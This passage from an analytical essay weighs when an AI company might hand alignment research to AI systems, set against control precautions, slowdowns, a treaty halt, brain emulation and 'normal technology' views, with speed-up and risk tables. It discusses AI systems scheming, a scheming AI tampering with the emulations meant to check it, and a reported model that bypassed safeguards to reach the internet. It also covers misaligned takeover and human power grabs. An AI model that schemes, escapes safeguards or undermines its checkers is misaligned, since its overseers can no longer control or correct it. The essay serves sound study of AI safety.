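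Their treatment of one exception is harder to accept. They would probably keep building towards the minimum even if precautions stopped working before it, accepting some risk of losing control in order to have more time for safety work at the higher level. This gives up the main reason to pause at the minimum, which was to study the system while it was contained.

They write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", but they claim that a company with only a few months available would probably do worse by using them in another way.

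### Decades of work in three months

The case for an early handover is strongest if there is far more conceptual work to do than supervised AIs could manage. A commentator on the forum LessWrong who diagrammed Greenblatt's argument gave numerical estimates for this, all of which are guesses.

Suppose a reckless competitor is three months away from AI that can improve itself very quickly. To deal with this, the responsible company has to build extremely powerful AI first, and doing so safely takes the equivalent of 25 to 125 years of research at the human pace. Then:

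*speed-up needed = years of work ÷ years available*

*25 ÷ 0.25 = 100 and 125 ÷ 0.25 = 500*

The commentator guesses that, with help from methods such as debate, people could check the work well enough to let it run at about 10 times human speed. Checking conceptual research properly means learning the new ideas, which takes about as long as doing the work. At that speed, the company would complete two and a half years of research before the deadline, between 2% and 10% of what it needs.

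AIs that nobody had to check might speed up research by a factor of 500. The commentator supposes that they think 50 times as fast as people and get three times as much done by working around the clock. Going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 speeds up the work by a factor of only 10 to 20, because extra researchers get in one another's way. Together, these guesses give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000 times, so some of them could be much too high and the estimate of 500 would still hold.

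The time available makes an enormous difference:

| Research needed | Speed-up needed in three months | In one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 10 | 2.5 | None |
| 25 years | 100 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 125 years | 500 | 125 | 12.5 |

In ten years, supervised AIs working at 10 times human speed could do 100 years of research. The example therefore supports an early handover only if the company has decades of work to do and only months to do it in. Both figures are guesses, and nobody has measured how much work there is.

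The example is also hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's point about speed. At 20 times human speed, the AIs would do only five years of research in three months, a fifth of the lowest guess. Greenblatt offered the 20 as an illustration, not a forecast. But if the work would take decades and the deadline is three months, AI speed matters a great deal, and the company would have to hope that the first AIs could quickly and safely build faster ones.

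### How long should the company study the system first?

Time spent studying the system comes out of the same three months. If the company studies it for two months before handing over, the AIs have one month left, and the speed-up they need rises to between 300 and 1,500 times. A company that waits too long may decide that its AIs are no longer fast enough and build more capable ones, which takes more time and makes scheming more of a worry.

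To see the trade-off more generally, suppose the company has a six-month lead and a 30% chance that its system is scheming. Each month of study halves that chance, perhaps because the staff find and fix problems. The handover fails if the system is scheming or if the AIs run out of time. If the AIs are quick, they have a 10% chance of running out of time when the company leaves them one month. If they are slow, the chance is 80%. In both cases, it halves with each extra month they get. These figures are invented:

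| Months of study | Chance the system is scheming | Chance of failure if the AIs are quick | Chance of failure if the AIs are slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 41% |
| 5 | 1% | 11% | 80% |

The best choice is three months of study if the AIs are quick and two if they are slow, a small difference. But a cautious company that spends five months on study does fairly well if the AIs are quick and fails four times out of five if they are slow.

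Greenblatt thinks the AIs will probably be quick, so he would use most of the company's lead before the handover. But he says the company won't be confident of this and will have to compare what another month of study would add with what another month would be worth to the AIs. He wouldn't delay much over faults that the company or the AIs would notice in time to prevent serious harm. In those cases, people and AIs could do the same work side by side for a while so the company could see whether the AIs were better.

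If further study stopped lowering the chance of scheming, it would only waste time. That could be a reason to hand over at once or not at all. In the deference essay, Greenblatt accepts that a company with very little time left might sensibly defer, as a last resort, to AIs it thought were *probably* scheming. The company would be doing so without positive trust in the AIs, because it believed every alternative was worse.

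### Where the argument could fail

Greenblatt favours handing over to the weakest system that can do the job, in large part because he expects larger models to scheme more. But they might scheme less if scheming comes mainly from careless training, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour across thousands of poorly designed tasks. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers could use a small number of excellent tasks and grade each one carefully. The recent evidence is hard to interpret, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor in tests but was also harder to monitor. Even if a larger model were less likely to scheme, it would be more likely to succeed if it did, so the company would need to know which effect was bigger.

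The timing of a failure also matters, although the table treats a disaster after one month as no worse than one after five. During those extra months, governments might agree to slow down, or the reckless competitor might run into trouble. If there is a 5% chance each month of something like this removing the need to hurry, a company that hands over four months earlier gives up about a 19% chance of it happening before the handover. This favours a later handover, particularly if the company thinks its system may well be scheming.

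The workload example and the table both omit the danger that *people* will use the AI to seize power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists a takeover of the United States or another democracy by a few people as a separate catastrophe from misalignment. Rodriguez and Cox recall that the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

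An AI that is good enough at strategy to manage the risks of AI is probably also good enough to help its owners plan a coup. Precautions do little to prevent this, because the people who control them may be the ones who would misuse the system. Positive trust doesn't solve the problem either if the AI is loyal to the wrong people. Greenblatt notes that a weaker system would do less damage in a power grab, but he thinks the danger is already very large when a handover becomes possible.

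This problem is especially awkward for a plan that relies on one company's lead. Greenblatt and Larsen's list of ways the situation could end well includes sharing a cheap alignment method with everyone and persuading governments to regulate competitors. It also includes the leading company sabotaging its competitors, or even taking over the world. By contrast, one principle of *AI 2040: Plan A* is to let several companies in several countries reach similar levels so that no project gets an overwhelming lead, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

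Finally, the company may not be responsible, though this plan and others assume it is. Redwood Research, for example, has published a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose sole objective is to reduce risk. Real leaders may have different priorities. Greenblatt describes leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk. Such leaders could use the case for an early handover as an excuse to skip the months of study that are supposed to come before it.

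### What developers will probably do

Some people doubt that companies will use their AIs for much alignment research. Most human researchers at AI companies work on making AI more capable, and a company that thinks this is the right use of its people may well think the same about its AIs. Companies already say they have to keep up with competitors, and the first to build AI as good as its own researchers can make the same argument, because a competitor will probably be only months behind.

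One reply is that a small share might be enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on alignment. If it later runs 100,000 AI researchers in the same proportions, 5,000 will work on alignment, a hundred times as many as before, but the number working on capabilities will also have grown a hundredfold, to 95,000. Whether 5,000 is enough depends on how quickly alignment gets harder as systems improve, which nobody knows. Alignment research may benefit more from the extra labour, since it tends to need less computing power.

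On the other hand, AI will probably speed up safety research less, because so much of it is hard to check. In one of the roadmap's estimates:

*speed-up of safety research = (speed-up of AI research)⁰·⁶*

When AI speeds up the labour in AI research 3 times, it speeds up safety research about 1.9 times, and a 15-times speedup gives safety research about 5. The exponent relating the two is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a company that keeps a fixed split between safety and other AI research will see safety fall further behind as its AIs improve. To maintain the current balance, it would have to move a growing share of its AI labour to safety.

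Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow their advice. They think companies will build too quickly and pass both thresholds without stopping, but will be slow to make a deliberate handover because they want to keep people involved. In the deference essay, Greenblatt suggests this is partly because handing decisions to an AI sounds more frightening than training a more powerful one. A company might therefore deny that it was deferring to its AIs, and so never have to show that they were fit for that role. Even after a deliberate handover, its leaders might ignore the AIs' advice to slow down.

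The company would then drift into a handover, as its overworked reviewers did, but with a system well above the minimum handover capability and perhaps too capable for it to control. Greenblatt and Larsen would prefer companies to measure both thresholds, watch for when they cross them, and hand over deliberately if that looks better than the alternatives. Both thresholds will be hard to measure. Red teams can estimate the maximum controllable capability by attacking the precautions. To find the minimum handover capability, the company has to judge whether an AI is good enough at conceptual research and strategy, the work people are worst at grading.

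## Can the handover be avoided?

The argument for positive trust assumes that somebody will want AI to do critical work that people can't check. A company whose competitor is three months behind may well want that. But the company might be able to leave the work to people, and governments might be able to give them enough time to do it.

### Keeping AI to work that people can check

The adviser could write software, look for inputs that make a prototype misbehave, and produce proofs that a computer can check. The staff would do the conceptual research themselves and decide whether to build the successor. They wouldn't need positive trust in the adviser, as long as they really checked its work and the precautions held.

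The price is speed. If AI does its share of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace:

*largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that people do*

If people do a fifth of the research, the project can go at most five times as fast, however good the AI is. The share they can afford to keep depends on the deadline. With the earlier guesses that making a very powerful AI safe takes 25 to 125 years of research at the human pace, the share that AI would have to do is:

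| Research needed | Three months available | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 99% | 96% | 60% |
| 125 years | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92% |

With three months, people could do at most 1% of the work themselves, and far more than 1% of alignment research is hard to check. With ten years and the lower guess, they could do 40%. This option is therefore of little use to a company in a close race, but it might work well for one with a decade.

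The table doesn't include the time people spend on checking. Somebody also has to decide which tasks are checkable, and a scheming AI adviser would want some uncheckable tasks to be classed as checkable.

### A ten-year slowdown

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a way to gain a decade. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They ban rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. Development continues at a more familiar pace, and people spend years working with AIs of roughly human ability.

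Each country puts its AI chips in sites that the other can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in such sites, and China could be similarly confident about American chips. A training run that takes a month on a tenth of a country's chips would take almost seven months on the hidden 1.5%, which gives inspectors and spies some time to notice.

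Developers would also publish what happens in their frontier training centres, including their training methods and alignment techniques, but data centres that serve customers would stay private. According to 80,000 Hours, this should speed up safety research and make cheating easier to spot. Critics worry that people could use a published technique to make existing downloadable models dangerous. Nobody can take back a published technique either, which is awkward for a plan that Rodriguez and Cox describe as an attempt to keep the whole process reversible.

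The slowdown postpones the need for trust. One member of the project has said that people should mostly be handing over to AIs by the end of the scenario, and that making those AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult. The delay could still be very valuable, because people would have ten years to learn how to detect scheming and could practise on systems they had a reasonable chance of controlling.

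### Halting the development of superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to stop sooner. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades and would begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research.

The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing AI and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

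The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods let people train an equally capable AI with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² calculations could produce an AI as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ at the start. A government that limited only the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the limit until it was monitoring ordinary computers.

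They accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could give perhaps one to ten people control of superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that a short pause would be enough if AI did the alignment research. Early AIs might be unable to solve the hardest problems, and building more capable ones to help would add to the danger. The plan also works only if the early AIs are aligned or people can get useful work out of misaligned ones. They consider each unlikely and think it would be hard to become justifiably confident in either.

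No handover would happen during the halt. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. This would still require positive trust, but people would have to establish it before building the system, with no competitor three months behind.

The halt might not last that long. If an agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 26% chance of collapsing within ten years and 60% within thirty. If chip factories had kept expanding in the meantime, the race could resume faster than before, so some people also favor shrinking the chip supply.

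Scher and colleagues also warn that delay makes a halt harder. Once someone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new AIs.

### Speeding up human thought

People could also try to keep up with AI through *whole brain emulation*, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer, perhaps much faster than the original. The company's reviewers have 800 hours a day to do 4,000 hours of checking. If their emulations worked the same eight hours at 50 times human speed, they could do 40,000 hours of checking a day.

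Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap describes emulation as a way to manage advanced AI at its own speed without trusting its judgement on hard-to-check tasks. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that emulation might take three to five years once fairly powerful AIs exist. That assumes a huge amount of AI labour and a budget that might grow to trillions of dollars. He thinks emulation would be very hard to achieve in the one to three years that the US government might secure, and almost hopeless in a company's lead of a few months. He is even less sure about increasing adults' intelligence biologically.

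A ten-year slowdown would leave time to build emulations of people. But AI would do much of that work, and a scheming AI could tamper with the emulations that were supposed to check it. Friends could talk to an emulation to see whether it remembered its life and reasoned like the original, but they might miss a small change to its judgement about AI. Greenblatt suggests that it may be better to first get AIs that aren't scheming, then use them for the project. These AIs wouldn't need the judgement required for a full handover, so this standard could still be easier to meet.

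Speed also doesn't help with everything. An emulated reviewer could read the 300-page report fifty times as fast and still be unable to find the flaw in it. And a fast human mind in charge of critical work would have great power, so people would need reasons to trust that person.

### AI that answers questions and wants nothing

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposes building AI that has no goals. His "Scientist AI" would come up with theories that might explain the available data, then use them to estimate how likely statements are to be true. People would use its explanations and predictions to decide what to do.

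Suppose the staff ask such a system how likely the successor is to resist being switched off, and it answers 3%. They can't check that number, so they still have to trust it. But if the system has no goals, it has no reason to distort its answers, and a good record becomes much better evidence. Staff could gather a thousand statements to which it had assigned a 3% probability and check whether about 30 turned out to be true. If so, they would have some reason to expect similar accuracy on questions nobody can check. The same record from a schemer would be weaker evidence, because a schemer could answer the checkable questions accurately and still lie about the successor.

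The company would therefore need good reason to believe that the system had no goals. The intentions of the system's designers wouldn't be enough, because training can produce tendencies that nobody asked for. The company could also turn the system into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out each answer.

Bengio also suggests using such a system to screen the actions of other AIs and block any whose estimated chance of doing harm is above a set limit. The limit would have to be extremely strict. If the adviser took 10,000 actions a day and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster within a year would be about 97%. Keeping that chance to 0.1% would require a limit of about one in 3.7 billion per action. Nobody could confirm by testing that the system estimated such small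 chances correctly.

### AI as a normal technology

These proposals all assume that AI could soon outgrow human control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and at a similar speed, with people in control throughout.

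They first argue that a capable AI gains power only when people put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators careful.

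They also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI, which they argue is the right comparison. In chess, a person with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves, but they think this is unusual because chess rewards fast calculation. In election forecasting, for example, they think skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control an AI system by auditing it, giving it only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. They agree that a person who must approve every action will end up approving actions without checking them, or lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines.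 Companies would have commercial reasons to supervise AI well. Among self-driving car companies, for example, the cautious Waymo is ahead, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks, failed.

On this view, handing critical work to AI is a mistake people can simply avoid. Drastic measures against superintelligence could also do harm by concentrating a useful technology in a few hands.

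The main difficulty is that adoption may not be slow inside an AI company. An AI adviser in a hospital might wait years for permission to treat anyone, but one that does AI research can start work the day it passes its tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks of AI come mainly from using it rather than developing it, but a company that has its AI adviser design its successor is using and developing AI at the same time.

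The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor helped run the experiment on open-ended research, and the agents' rejected papers fit his view that the hardest parts of a job resist automation. But he and Narayanan had also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay had already discounted tests like this, since people often give to charity willingly, so the result doesn't refute their prediction. It does make it seem less likely that people are already near the limit of persuasion.

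Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AI and people who use AI also depends on the AI assistants being honest. If the staff can understand the adviser's report only with the help of another AI, they need some reason to trust that AI. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and they don't claim to know what will follow the world they describe. Even if their view holds for several decades, the question of trust could return later.

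### What developers did and said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models the same month. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an internal model had bypassed safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

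On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. If a company trained a new frontier model every six months, the voluntary wait would cover about 8% of the interval and the legal one up to half. Either wait would give staff time to study a model before it helped build the next one, but wouldn't help them judge work they couldn't follow.

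OpenAI's proposed limits on capability go further in principle. *People must remain in control of the future* defines the limits relative to people, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that they could rise as people become more capable. OpenAI's leaders also strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If the limits ensured that people could still check AI's work, the company might never need to hand over its critical work. But OpenAI has not said where it would set the limits, and it still aims to build an automated AI researcher.

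Critics doubt that either company has a way to avoid a handover. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that many people accuse Anthropic of "Handoverism", or planning to let AI take control. He thinks Anthropic has no plan at all.

### Would a cautious country be overtaken?

Developers that are more cautious than their rivals lose ground to them. OpenAI said that its September pause set it back, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Greenblatt and Larsen call a leading company's decision to stop and let others pass "self immolation". They think it might look right in hindsight, but they don't expect chief executives to choose it.

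Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners are common and that regulation has often ended them. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed at the expense of safety until governments made them bear more of the cost. But no single government can set the rules for AI developers in both the United States and China, as one could for all the steamboats on its rivers.

Suppose two equally matched countries face a 20% chance of catastrophe if either races, and 5% if both slow down. Each country counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and being overtaken as a loss of 50. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being overtaken. One country's average losses are then:

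| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 29 | 60 |
| It races | 20 | 40 |

The country loses less by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both countries would lose less if both slowed down (29 each) than if both raced (40 each). Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat on a slowdown. If a country that is caught in time returns to a race, cheating no longer reduces its losses once inspectors catch it in more than about 44% of cases.

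That figure depends heavily on how dangerous the governments think a race would be. If they think the chance of catastrophe is 2% with a race and 0.5% with a slowdown, inspectors would have to catch a cheat about 95% of the time, and both sides would gain very little from the deal. Whether leaders believe the danger is real may therefore matter more than better inspections.

So far, governments haven't changed the incentives much. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios report, says there were still no new US laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", arguing that only large companies could afford to comply. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still says that stopping or pausing development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because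 authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

A handover is likely if nothing changes, but it can still be avoided. Governments can still evaluate a treaty to slow AI development with the help of human experts and AI advisers whose work those experts can partly check. If they wait until the advisers are far more capable, they may have to rely on AI to tell them whether people should stay in charge.
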